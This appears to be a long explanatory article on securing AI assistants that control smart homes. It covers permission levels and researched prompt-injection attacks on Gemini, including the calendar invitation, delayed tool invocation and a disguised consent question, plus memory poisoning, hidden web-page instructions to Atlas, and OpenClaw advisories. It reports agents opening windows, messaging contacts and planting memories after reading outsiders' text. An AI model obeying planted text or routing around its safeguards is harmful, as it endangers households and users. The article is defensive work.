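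That limit still appears to apply, although Google now describes it more briefly. Willison's *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* quotes an earlier version of the help page that listed gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. The current page gives only unlocking a door as an example. Google still says Gemini cannot complete PIN-protected actions, so gates and garage doors should remain off limits if their manufacturers follow the certification rules. In August 2025, ElPell asked in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* about opening a garage door from a watch, and a Google community specialist confirmed that Gemini blocks such actions.

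Google has relaxed other limits. Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta* reported that Gemini could not broadcast messages or run routines (saved sequences of commands). It can now do both, though it skips unsupported actions in routines. According to Google's January 2026 release notes, automations can arm a security system, with "no disarm yet". The "yet" suggests that Google does not consider this limit permanent.

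The PIN list mainly covers burglary and surveillance risks and does not include ovens. In January, Google excluded smart ovens from new automation actions that could start washers and coffee machines. By the end of March, people could ask Gemini for Home, the version of Gemini for Google's speakers and displays, to preheat an oven. Preheating is useful before cooking, but it is a fire risk if nobody is home.

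Alexa's unlocking command is off by default, and the customer has to enable it for the device in the Alexa app. Amazon still documented this default on 30 September 2026. The information on PINs and routines is older. When the feature was new, Consumer Reports said that customers had to speak a PIN every time and that three wrong attempts disabled voice unlocking. The lock manufacturer Schlage (2023) said customers could also include unlocking in Alexa routines. Anyone who adds unlocking to a routine should check whether it still needs the PIN, especially if the routine can run when nobody is there to speak one.

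Alexa's alarm controls follow the same pattern. Amazon's *Alexa arm my security system* says that to disarm by voice, customers must enable the feature and use a PIN or voice code. Konnected, which makes garage openers and alarm panels, says the code protects against disarming only "where configured", so a resident can't assume the installer set one up.

Apple relies on the owner's device instead of a PIN. Apple's *Control your home with Siri* says users must unlock their device before Siri will unlock a door. The lock manufacturer Tedee says the device must be an iPhone, iPad or Mac, and that a request to a HomePod speaker will not work. iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* explained the original reason, which was that HomePod could not tell voices apart at the time, so a thief could have asked Siri through a window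 to open the door. The restriction was still in place in December 2025, when *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* complained of having to unlock an iPhone for every garage request.

Requiring a PIN and requiring an unlocked phone protect against different threats. A visitor can overhear a spoken PIN and use it later, but can't easily unlock a resident's phone. A PIN is probably stronger against a hostile message, because the phone is often already unlocked when its owner asks about messages. Apple's risk evaluation might still trigger a confirmation request in that case.

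### What the SmartThings study found

Home platforms were granting too much access before they had language models. Samsung's SmartThings lets outside developers publish small programs called SmartApps. *Tyche* (2018) reports that when a user installed a SmartApp, it requested a capability, such as reading a motion sensor. SmartThings then listed every device in the home that supported that capability, and the user chose which to share. Each capability covered a group of related functions.

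In 2016 Fernandes and colleagues examined 499 SmartApps using static analysis, which studies programs without running them. According to *Beware of the App!* (2019), they found that 55 per cent had more privileges than they needed, largely because of flaws in the design of the SmartThings platform. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) lists the main flaws. Capabilities were too broad, so an app that only needed to lock a door at night could also receive the power to unlock it. The connection between an app and a device was too broad as well, so an app given access for one purpose could also use the device's other functions. SmartThings also did too little to protect event data, the reports devices send about what has happened.

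Because of these flaws, a SmartApp could lock or unlock a front door without the permission that SmartThings' own documentation required, according to *A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* (2018). The study distinguishes permissions that cover too much from permissions that a platform enforces incorrectly. Residents can often spot overly broad permissions on a settings screen, but finding enforcement errors takes testing.

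The 55 per cent figure is the share of apps that could do more than their function required, and it does not show that developers misused the extra access. No equivalent figure exists for assistants, because an assistant has no fixed function to compare with its permissions.

Later platforms have corrected some of these flaws. *Tyche* proposed grouping permissions by risk instead of function, which would put locking and unlocking in separate groups. Amazon now separates the two commands and disables unlocking by default. Google lets users share one lock with an outside app and keep the others private. But Gemini's own permission covers the whole home, which again gives a program broad access to devices and relies on Google's list of withheld commands to limit the damage.

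### Why homes need different rules from phones

An assistant's mistake in controlling home devices can have physical effects that cannot be undone. Researchers have already used a planted calendar invitation to operate home devices through Gemini. If a message makes an assistant add a false appointment, the user can delete it, but if the assistant opens a window and a burglar gets in, closing the window does not recover the stolen property. Google warns that Gemini's home controls are "for convenience only" and tells users not to rely on them where a failure to start or stop could injure someone.

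A home also has several users, and some of them never agreed to the assistant's permissions. One resident can connect Gemini to devices the whole household shares. When somebody switches a home to Gemini for Home, the assistant immediately becomes available to everyone there, and the household cannot switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Household managers can limit searches of camera recordings to people whose voices Google recognises, or open them to guests and children. By default, Google also filters the answers it gives guests on sensitive topics. These settings control what people can find out, but they do not stop a guest from turning off the heating.

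Apple's Home app offers finer permissions for human visitors, letting owners give trusted people access to locks, garage doors and alarms for as long as the owners choose. Owners could similarly give an assistant temporary access to a named device, but the assistant would still need a reliable way to tell who was speaking.

Speech is also difficult to handle because people often talk near an assistant without talking to it. In April 2026 Google released a feature that keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after an answer, for guests as well as residents, along with better detection of background conversation. Mistaking conversation for a command is tolerable if it only produces an unwanted answer, but may not be if it turns on an appliance.

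*PromptShield Home* (2026) tests these distinctions with 19 scenarios that researchers acted out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In seven, someone speaks without addressing the assistant, and the correct response is to do nothing. Other scenarios come in pairs that differ in one important detail, such as a real fall and a yoga pose, or an empty room and an occupied one. The set is too small to show how often assistants get these distinctions wrong in real homes, but it shows that the right response to the same device command can vary with context outside the command.

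Permission to control a thermostat, for example, covers a heating setting whether or not it is safe at the time. A setting that only saves fuel in an empty house in spring could endanger a frail person overnight in January. *From Ideal to Real* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate residents in safety tests, includes rules that keep temperature and humidity within set ranges when people are at home or asleep.

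### Rating the household's commands

The residents can allow for these differences by rating commands instead of devices. For each command, they should assume that an outsider chose it and sent it at the worst possible time. They can then ask whether reversing the command would also reverse the harm, how bad the harm could be, and whether it matters if someone is at home.

The answers determine which of four permission levels each command gets. The assistant can use a *free* command without further approval in a run the household allows. A *limited* command works only under conditions that ordinary software checks. An *approved* command needs an adult's agreement each time. The assistant has no tool for a *withheld* command, so residents must use a key, a switch or the device's own app.

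| Command | Can the residents reverse it? | Worst plausible harm | Does it matter who is at home? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn lights on or off | Yes, at once | A fall on dark stairs | Yes, if someone is on the stairs | Free, except stair lights at night |
| Set heating between 16 and 22 degrees | Yes, within hours | Wasted fuel | Slightly | Limited to that range |
| Turn heating off | Yes, but not the damage from burst pipes | Burst pipes or a dangerously cold bedroom | Yes, because people may be asleep, or away and unaware | Approved |
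| Close the window | Usually | Trapped fingers | Yes, if someone is near it | Limited to a motor that stops on contact |
| Open the window | The window, but not a burglary | A burglary or a child's fall | Yes, for different reasons | Approved with an adult at home, otherwise withheld |
| Lock the front door | Yes, with a key | A resident stuck outside | Slightly, if the door opens by hand from inside | Free |
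| Unlock the front door | The lock, but not a break-in | A stranger in the house | Serious either way | Withheld |
| Check whether the door is locked | No, once an outsider knows | A burglar learns the door is open | Yes, an empty house is more exposed | Free for residents, approved before sharing |

These ratings are a judgement for one household. A family with a toddler might not let the assistant open windows at all, while a wheelchair user who can't reach a window might accept more risk because they need the assistant to open it.

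The window needs two permission levels because opening it can let in a burglar, while closing it mostly risks trapped fingers. A single permission would be too strict for closing or too loose for opening. Google's PIN rule has this problem because it covers opening and closing a window together, although it separates unlocking from locking and disarming from arming. A resident who wants the window shut when rain starts would need the same PIN as for opening it.

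A resident whose assistant isn't allowed to unlock the door can still let the courier in with the lock's own app after hearing the message. Keyless entry doesn't require a model either. In November 2026, Google announced digital keys for Android that open compatible doors when the user taps a phone or approaches.

The levels that depend on occupancy need trustworthy evidence of it, such as a motion sensor or the location of residents' phones. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the software should choose the stricter level. A message claiming that everyone is at home should never count as evidence, since a burglar could send it.

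A routine needs the permission level of its most sensitive action. If "good morning" turns on the lights, raises the heating and opens the window, the whole routine needs the window's level of permission. Apple has applied this principle to HomePod and Apple TV, which 9to5Mac reported could not run a saved scene that included unlocking a door. The garage owner who complained about Apple's restriction had heard of a workaround that uses a dummy switch to start an automation. The assistant would treat the dummy as an ordinary switch, so the residents would have to check what it triggers and give it the garage door's permission level.

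## How messages and invitations have taken control of assistants

Researchers have twice made Google's Gemini operate home devices using text that an outsider could send, first in a calendar invitation and then in a message notification. In the second attack, the user's "yes" to a harmless question counted as permission to open a window, so software that requires a resident's approval for a command must also recognise that approval correctly.

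### How an invitation opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair assumed an attacker with few resources. The attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email, send an invitation or share a document, but has no expertise in attacking machine learning systems. The victim uses Gemini for everyday jobs such as checking meetings and controlling appliances. The attack takes effect when the victim asks Gemini about their emails, events or files.

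Whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar depends on the victim's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The stricter settings help against strangers, but the researchers point out that the attacker may well be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse who wants to locate them. Google also warns that the "known senders" setting may show people that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage users from choosing it.

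Gemini's design nominally separated the calendar from the home controls. A main model, called the orchestrator, planned each job and passed parts of it to smaller agents, each with the tools for one service. The calendar agent could not start the Google Home agent, and its working context stayed private. But it had to return its answers to the orchestrator, and an answer about the week's events included their titles. The attacker's title therefore entered the context of the orchestrator, which could call the home tools.

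As a second safeguard, Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted text, according to *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger had already found a way around this, which he called delayed tool invocation. The planted text tells the model to act after the user's next routine reply rather than immediately. In the calendar experiments, the victim asked about their meetings, Gemini listed them, and the victim thanked it. Gemini then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

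The delay worked because the safeguard depended on timing. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes the safeguard as a check on what the agent does right after reading an email. By the time the victim said thank you, Gemini had finished reading, and the latest input came from the legitimate user. The safeguard did not connect the command to the invitation, so the thank-you had the same effect as a request, even though it asked for nothing.

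The thank-you also started a new run, so the attack would still have succeeded if a designer had withheld the home tools only during the run that read the calendar. The restriction would have to last as long as the invitation's text remained in the model's context.

It is less clear why Gemini could open the window, given Google's PIN rule for windows. The researchers' window may have used a device type without that requirement. A household with a motorised window should test what Gemini can do with it instead of relying on the rule.

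### The 14 scenarios and their risk ratings

The study covers 14 scenarios across Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. In some, the planted text only changed Gemini's answers, for example by adding abuse or an investment tip. In others, Gemini changed the calendar, operated home devices or opened apps on an Android phone. By making the phone open a web address, the researchers could estimate the victim's location, start a download, or send the titles of six meetings to a server that logged them. Opening a Zoom link streamed video of the victim.

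The researchers say they recorded videos of all 14 scenarios, but the paper describes new experiments for only 11. They infer from other results that the phishing attack and the worm (an attack that spreads itself to the victim's contacts) would work, and they rely on Rehberger's earlier research for the scenario in which disinformation is stored in Gemini's memory.

To rate the risks, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. A scenario's impact is the highest of its scores for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most scenarios needed a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2), and the attacker could act at any time (3). These scores average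 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

| Scenarios | Risk as found | Estimated risk with the researchers' safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing, stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, switching on the boiler, turning on lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
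| Disinformation in memory | Low | Very low |

The paper rates 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical, although its list has ten out of 14, or 71 per cent. A bigger problem is that "very likely" is easy to misread, because the score measures how easily someone could mount an attack, not how often attacks are tried or succeed. The impact scores also involve some judgement. Opening a window is rated severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, but critical only for privacy, because someone could photograph the user through it.

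The right-hand column assumes five safeguards working together:

- stricter isolation between agents
- filters on agents' inputs and outputs
- limits on chains of tool calls
- a comparison of what the model does with and without the outside text
- user confirmation when outside data could affect an action

The researchers assumed that an attacker would then need doctoral-level AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. These assumptions lower the average likelihood to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". The paper reports no test of the combination, so these ratings are informed guesses.

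Google deployed a different set of defences. The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and by late June Google had extended user confirmations for sensitive operations, tightened its handling of links and improved a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes Google's wider approach. Google also reran the original attacks, along with many variations. In its statement for the researchers' paper, it called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on a live product.

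### How one "yes" came to mean two things

On 17 August 2025, less than two months after that statement, Yair reported that hostile text could also reach Gemini through the tool in its Utilities feature that reads Android notifications aloud. His employer, the security company SafeBreach, published the details in June 2026. An attacker could use any app that posts message notifications, including WhatsApp, Slack and the phone's text messaging app, and did not have to get past a calendar's invitation settings.

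In the simplest version of the attack, Gemini called no further tools. Yair's notification made it announce a fake message from the victim's manager, asking the victim to upload work documents to a shared folder. Yair then found that he didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts. Gemini had already loaded the other notifications into its context, so he could use the planted text to make Gemini attribute the fake message to the first real sender in the queue. An attacker could therefore send the same text to thousands of strangers, and Gemini would attribute the message to someone each of them knew.

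Withholding tools would not have prevented this, because the user had asked the assistant to read messages aloud. The check on the sender's identity failed because the model composed the whole spoken sentence, including the name, so a stranger's text could change who the message seemed to come from. Ordinary software could instead take the name from the notification, though the message itself could still mislead. The danger is greatest for people who rely on the voice alone. A driver, for example, can't easily check the screen when the household's assistant attributes a request to another resident.

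To operate the window, Yair had to get past Google's new defences. The older delayed technique now failed every time he tried it. Gemini opened the window if the user asked directly, or if the planted text made Gemini ask whether to open it and the user replied "yes". Yair inferred that a check compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission. He tested Gemini without access to Google's code, so the real mechanism may differ.

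If he was right, an attacker needed only a question that the software would recognise but the user would miss. Yair found two ways to produce one. In the first, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked in English whether the user needed anything else. A user who knew no Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and answer the second. The other method relied on the fact that Gemini did not read the text of clickable links aloud. Gemini displayed the question about the window as a link and said aloud that it had encountered an error and asked if the user was still there. Combining the methods hid the question best, because the Chinese text appeared only in the unspoken link.

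In both versions, the user answered an innocent question and Gemini opened the window. The user had agreed to what they heard, but the safeguard apparently relied on the written record of the conversation, which the attacker had partly written. Voice assistants make this attack easier because they ask questions and then turn on the microphone for the reply.

Google had said in June that it would require the user's explicit approval for risky operations, including device control. A "yes" in conversation is weak approval if outside text can influence the assistant's question. If ordinary software had built the confirmation from the actual tool call and displayed it outside the conversation, the user would at least have seen that it involved the window.

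Yair controlled windows, lights and a boiler this way, and got the phone to join a Zoom meeting and stream live video. The video call exposed a separate flaw in how Gemini checked links. Gemini refused to open addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service did not consider safe, but it followed redirects without asking the user, so an address on a reputable domain could forward the phone to Zoom. Yair simulated this by making the test phone treat a local server as SafeBreach's own website. A real attacker would have needed a domain with a clean record, which Yair says is easy to obtain.

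### Google's successive fixes

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the notification attacks. SafeBreach's account mentions no change to how Gemini decides whether a user has agreed to an action. A better classifier may catch a hostile notification before it reaches the model, but one that gets through could still exploit the weakness in the consent check.

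Earlier fixes had also left part of the problem in place. Rehberger described delayed tool invocation in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, after testing the assistant when it was still called Bard. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that Google responded to earlier data thefts by restricting Gemini's ability to display links. Google took no further action against delayed tool invocation itself because there was no known way left to get the data out. The calendar attacks later used the same technique to reach home devices.

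The November fix may not have been the last one needed either. Unofficial notes on Rehberger's work, *Delayed Tool Invocation*, describe an attack that got past the controls Google added after the calendar study. He gave a document a title that resembled a home command, and a Google Home speaker then broadcast his message. Rehberger hypothesizes that the activation check treated the title as evidence of what the user wanted. The notes are a weak source, but the failure they describe is plausible because it again involves software treating an outsider's words as the user's intention.

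Google has since written that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. That is a reasonable position for a company that has to keep a popular product running, and each fix has made attacks harder. But it also means that fixing an attack is poor evidence that a permission is safe. Designers should set permissions so that the household's window stays closed even when the classifier misses something.

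### Memory and scheduled tasks

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses prompt injections as multistage attacks, notes that the text planted in the invitation could take effect again whenever the user asked about their calendar, though this was not guaranteed. The user could end the attack by deleting the event, if they recognised it as the cause.

Changes to an assistant's stored memory remain after the original message has gone. Rehberger demonstrated this with a document that a user asked Gemini to summarise. The summary ended with an offer to say more, and when the user accepted, Gemini stored a false nickname, age and set of opinions. It later repeated the false age in answer to a question. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact.

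In the calendar study, Yair and his colleagues had failed to change Gemini's memory or create recurring actions, and he suspected that Google guarded these features more strictly. The false "yes" made Gemini do both. It saved the user's name as "Danny" and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. SafeBreach says Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so a false entry planted through a phone could also affect their tablet or smart speaker.

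A wrong name in an assistant's memory does little harm, but a stored claim that the residents always let couriers in would be more useful to a burglar. Neither researcher showed a false memory leading to a home command. Because one mistaken approval can affect many later runs, a permission model should treat saving a memory or creating a schedule as a sensitive action. Rehberger recommends explicit confirmation before an assistant saves anything. Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved entry when it updates its memory, but this is of little use to someone driving.

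To avoid the risk, users can disconnect Utilities or turn off the Google app's access to notifications, according to The Hacker News. Turning off notification access is the narrower choice because, according to Google's help page, disconnecting Utilities would also stop Gemini from setting alarms and opening apps.

### How far the evidence goes

These experiments show that the attacks were possible on real products, but not how reliable or common they were. The calendar researchers tested only their own accounts. SafeBreach, a security company, has a commercial interest in the subject, and Yair worked on both studies. Neither study reports success rates for the attacks that worked. Yair gives a rate only for the old delayed technique, which Gemini refused every time he tried it, and he doesn't say how many times he tried. Google has since changed Gemini, so the results describe it as it was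 in 2025.

The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the notification technique outside research. That is only partly reassuring, because a victim who found a window open would have little reason to suspect that a text message had caused it.

No researcher appears to have published an attack in which a message took control of Siri's or Alexa+'s tools. The nearest result for Apple is RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, which tested the language model that Apple builds into its devices for apps to use. The researchers combined a specially computed string of gibberish with a trick for writing text backwards, and forced the model to produce output of their choice in 76 of 100 tests. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The researchers controlled only what the model wrote, so their result doesn't show that a courier's message could make Siri unlock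 a door.

Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* warns that indirect prompt injection threatens the new Siri too. This warning is a reason to expect similar attempts, but not evidence that one has succeeded. Findings may be scarce partly because Apple and Amazon only recently gave their assistants such broad abilities.

Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes experiments that the security firm Zenity presented in August 2026. Researchers asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter, but hidden instructions on the web page led it to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact. In another experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete it, and Rufus did so without any injected instructions.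 A household that blocks one assistant from taking an action should therefore check whether that assistant can ask another to do it.

### What a ban on notification triggers would have changed

Both attacks on Gemini began when a user asked it to read something. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also notes this about the second attack. A ban on notification triggers alone would therefore not have prevented either attack.

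A ban still has some value, and the scoring system in *Invitation Is All You Need!* gives a rough idea of how much. An attack scores 2 for user involvement if it relies on a common request from the user, and 3 if it needs no user action. For an unprotected assistant, the extra point makes no difference, because the attacks already count as "very likely". With the researchers' five safeguards in place, it would raise the average likelihood from 1.17 to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and the six threats rated medium would become high. The scores are too subjective to put much weight on one point, but they suggest that a ban is most useful alongside other safeguards and does little without them.

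The researchers also warned about software that runs a model whenever data arrives, citing Apple's automatic notification summaries as an example. A summariser with no tools can do little harm beyond misleading its reader, but the same design in an assistant that controls a home would remove a step that both Gemini attacks depended on.

Yair's recurring task nearly removed the need for the user to ask Gemini to read messages. Once Gemini had agreed to read recent messages every evening, an attacker could send new text in time for the next reading. The text would still have had to pass the checks on sensitive tools. But a ban on notification triggers would allow the task, because it would start at a set time.

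## Deciding whether a notification may start an action

A ban on notification triggers is the strictest of four policies that assistants now follow. The other three let a notification produce a suggestion that does nothing until the user taps it, trigger a rule that the user wrote, or start an agent that chooses its own tools. Companies mix these policies, and Google has features that follow at least three of them. Anyone judging an assistant therefore has to check each feature separately.

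### Only the user starts a run

Google states the strict policy in *Android's Agentic Future*, which says that Gemini "starts to automate a task only when you tell it to". The promise covers app automation, in which Gemini operates other apps on the phone. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* reported the same limit and a rule that the user must confirm any purchase.

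The best argument for this policy is that every run comes from a user's request, so an outsider can't choose when the assistant runs, and software can check the tool calls against what the user asked for. The policy also needs no system for deciding which senders to trust, so it avoids the flaws such a system could have.

The main drawback of making an assistant wait for a request is that it does nothing when nobody can ask, such as when a pipe bursts while the residents are asleep. The policy also offers little protection once a user asks about messages, which is how both attacks on Gemini began.

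### Suggestions that wait for a tap

Magic Cue, a feature of Google's Pixel 10 phones, looks for useful information on the phone and offers it as a button. According to Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue*, it can show a flight time when someone texts to ask about it, or open the calendar when someone asks whether the user is free. Users choose which apps supply the data. In May 2026, Android Authority's *This Android feature can predict your every move* reported that Google had begun releasing a similar feature, Contextual suggestions. Earlier reports had described it as a toned-down Magic Cue for a broader range of Android phones.

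This policy lets a model do tedious work, such as finding a flight in an old email, while the user decides what to do with the result. A planted instruction can change which actions the phone suggests, but the phone takes none of them until the user chooses one.

A misleading suggestion can still do harm. Google tells users to check suggestions that involve new contact details, invoices, payment reminders, calendar invitations or changed appointments, which a fraudster might want to alter. Suggestions could also make it easier to give information away. If a stranger texted "What time is your flight on Friday?", the user could answer with one tap. Looking up the flight by hand gives the user time to wonder who is asking. Google lists no setting that limits suggestions to messages from known contacts.

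In Android Authority's month-long test on a Pixel 10 Pro, Magic Cue never appeared in the reviewer's everyday text conversations, and one of its prompts showed the wrong flight. Google may have improved it since. A wrong suggestion does little damage if the user notices it, but an agent that replied by itself would have sent someone the wrong flight details.

### Rules the user wrote beforehand

Apple's Shortcuts app lets users save a sequence of actions and choose what triggers it. In Apple's *What's new in Shortcuts*, an engineer demonstrates a shortcut that runs only when a food delivery app posts a notification containing the word "arriving". The shortcut turns on the porch lights and announces the delivery on a HomePod. Ordinary software checks the app and the word without passing the notification to an AI model.

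The notification trigger is new in iOS 27. In *Home Assistant Notifications That Run Apple Shortcuts*, Seaman (2026) used a notification from Home Assistant to turn on an iPad's Sleep focus, and says such automations run even when the device is locked. Seaman explains in *iOS 27 Flips the Script* that users can filter notifications by message, title and subtitle. Home Assistant can also start its own automations when an email arrives.

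In iOS 15, Apple did not let email automations run without asking the user. Cassinelli's *All Automations Now Run Immediately In Shortcuts (Notifications Required)* described later beta versions that removed this restriction for emails and messages. Apple's *Add automations to Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* now lists both as triggers for automations that can run without confirmation, and says the user is not notified when they run.

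Apple's *Communication triggers in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* explains that a message automation can filter by sender, by phrase or by both. If the user specifies only a phrase, any stranger who guesses it can trigger the automation.

The best argument for fixed rules is that the user can judge the action before any message arrives. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Upgrades Apple's Shortcuts App in a Huge Way* (2026) reports that users can describe the porch-light rule in ordinary words and Apple's model will assemble it. The model does this before there is any delivery notice that could mislead it.

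The drawback is that users have to foresee what they will need, and word filters make crude mistakes. A filter for "arriving" would match "Your parcel will not be arriving today" and miss "your driver is nearly there".

Google Play's policy restricts apps that use Android's accessibility interface, which lets software read and operate the screen on behalf of disabled people. These apps may follow a fixed script that a person has defined, but they may not "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google explains in *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) that an autonomous app can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The clarified policy took effect on 28 January 2026.

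### Agents that wake up and choose their own tools

Events can start a run in several ways in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention. Other services can start runs through webhooks, which are web addresses that receive events. Users can also write standing orders, which give the agent "permanent operating authority" for the kinds of work they define.

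According to OpenClaw's *Android app*, the app can also forward the phone's notifications to the agent as events. Forwarding is off by default. Users who turn it on can choose which apps to include, set quiet hours and change the default limit of 20 notifications a minute. The app never forwards notifications from WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Signal, because OpenClaw connects to those services directly and might otherwise reply in the wrong conversation. OpenClaw's *Security* says that on most chat channels an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message.

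Xiaomi has built a similar agent, miclaw, into the phone itself. CGTN (2026) reported that it has more than 50 capabilities, including reading and writing text messages and controlling home devices. BestHub's *Xiaomi Miclaw* describes a demonstration in which a notification about a ticket purchase triggers the agent to arrange transport, accommodation and reminders, using six tools in seven steps. The agent asks the user before using sensitive tools, such as those that send texts or create calendar events.

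Letting an assistant choose how to respond to a notification is attractive because nobody has to foresee the details. A fixed rule could add a flight to the calendar, but a good time to leave for the airport depends on the traffic, the weather and the rest of the day. Hazards in the home are even harder to plan for, since no family could list them all in advance. According to Jimmy Song's *Xiaomi Miloco*, Xiaomi's home system Miloco runs on top of OpenClaw, watches the home's cameras and raises alerts about hazards such as a child playing with knives, with no preset rules. These alerts respond to what happens in the home, so they are weak support for letting a stranger's text determine which tools an assistant uses.

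Google's Gemini Spark falls between a fixed rule and an open-ended agent, because the user sets the condition and the goal while the model works out the steps. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says a schedule can run at a set time or in response to an event. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* includes a prompt for adding booking details to a travel spreadsheet whenever a confirmation arrives by email.

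The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reports that Spark can also receive tasks through its own Gmail address, so a reviewer should find out whose emails count as tasks. Google did not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland or the United Kingdom as of July 2026, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks and warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action.

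### What has gone wrong with always-on agents

When outside events can trigger an agent, the software around the model has to track where each event came from. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an event can enter its prompt as a line that begins "System:". Four security advisories from March and April 2026 describe failures to track the source of events.

The first concerned who could send an event. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg* (2026), a program with a shared access token could connect without pairing, as if it were a user's device, and send events that started agent requests.

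OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) describes a flaw, scored 8.5 for severity, that let text from "wake" events enter the prompt as trusted system text. The sender had to authenticate, but an authenticated service can easily pass on text that a stranger wrote.

A third flaw left runs with too much authority. OpenClaw was supposed to lower a run's privileges below the owner's when an event contained untrusted content. OSV's *CVE-2026-43566* explains that this check skipped webhook events, so the runs those events triggered kept authority similar to the owner's. CIRCL's *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026) lists 2026.4.14 as the first fixed version.

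The fourth, in GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026), had low severity. OpenClaw isolated some runs that webhooks had started, but labelled their output as trusted when it reached the main session.

These advisories describe flaws but can't show how often anyone exploited them. They probably also understate the danger, because OpenClaw does not treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability and usually closes such reports unless they show that an attacker bypassed a security boundary. That policy is defensible for a project that can't repair the underlying models. But if a message only causes an agent to misuse a tool it already has, the incident may never appear in an advisory.

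OpenClaw has a much safer design for email. In OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger*, software compares the sender's address with the user's list before any text reaches a model. By default, it also requires the message to pass DMARC, a standard for checking that an email comes from the domain in its address. The email then goes to a separate reader agent, which in the sample configuration may use only one tool, which checks its session status. OpenClaw suggests testing the setup by emailing yourself an instruction to follow a link and run a command. The reader agent should only summarise the email.

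ClawDocs' *Automation & Integrations*, a third-party guide, similarly recommends that webhook users send untrusted text to an agent with restricted tools and never to the channel that wakes the main agent. With this setup, an email can wake an agent without letting its sender influence the household's tools.

### Counting what an outsider can choose

Suppose one household has three fixed rules that outsiders can trigger. A delivery notice turns on the porch light, the doorbell flashes the lamps, and a message from the school makes a resident's phone ring loudly. Another household lets an agent with 20 tools read every message. For a fair comparison, an outsider gets up to five steps in each home. In the first, each step is an event that triggers one rule, and in the second, each step is a tool call the agent makes in response to a single message. With *n* choices at each step, there are *n*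 + *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴ + *n*⁵ possible sequences.

| | Three fixed rules | Twenty freely chosen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for the first step | 3 | 20 |
| Sequences of one to five steps | 363 | 3,368,420 |
| The same, if each tool has ten possible settings | 363 | About 322 billion |
| Combinations, ignoring order, repeats and settings | 7 | 21,699 |

The figures indicate how much somebody would have to check to be sure that no outcome was dangerous. They don't measure the chance of harm, because most of the longer sequences are pointless and a well-trained model would refuse many of the harmful ones. A resident can think through seven combinations, but nobody will review 21,699. Even that number doesn't include the arguments each tool can take, and a tool that sends messages can take any text.

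Two tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Reading the calendar reveals nothing to outsiders, and sending a text is routine, but an agent that reads the calendar and then sends a text can tell a burglar when the house will be empty.

Fixed rules are worse than a model in one respect, because a rule fires every time a message matches its filter, whereas a model might ignore 99 hostile messages out of 100. However, an attacker who can start runs can keep trying. If each message had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would work would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. OpenClaw's default limit on forwarded notifications would let 100 through in five minutes. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that resists a message once will often resist it again, but an attacker can also vary the wording.

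With a fixed rule, an outsider can choose only when a known action happens, but that can be enough to cause harm. For example, a rule that unlocks the front door whenever a message contains "parcel" would let in any burglar who guessed the word. The residents should create a rule only if they would accept its action at the worst possible moment, the same test they used to rate the household's commands.

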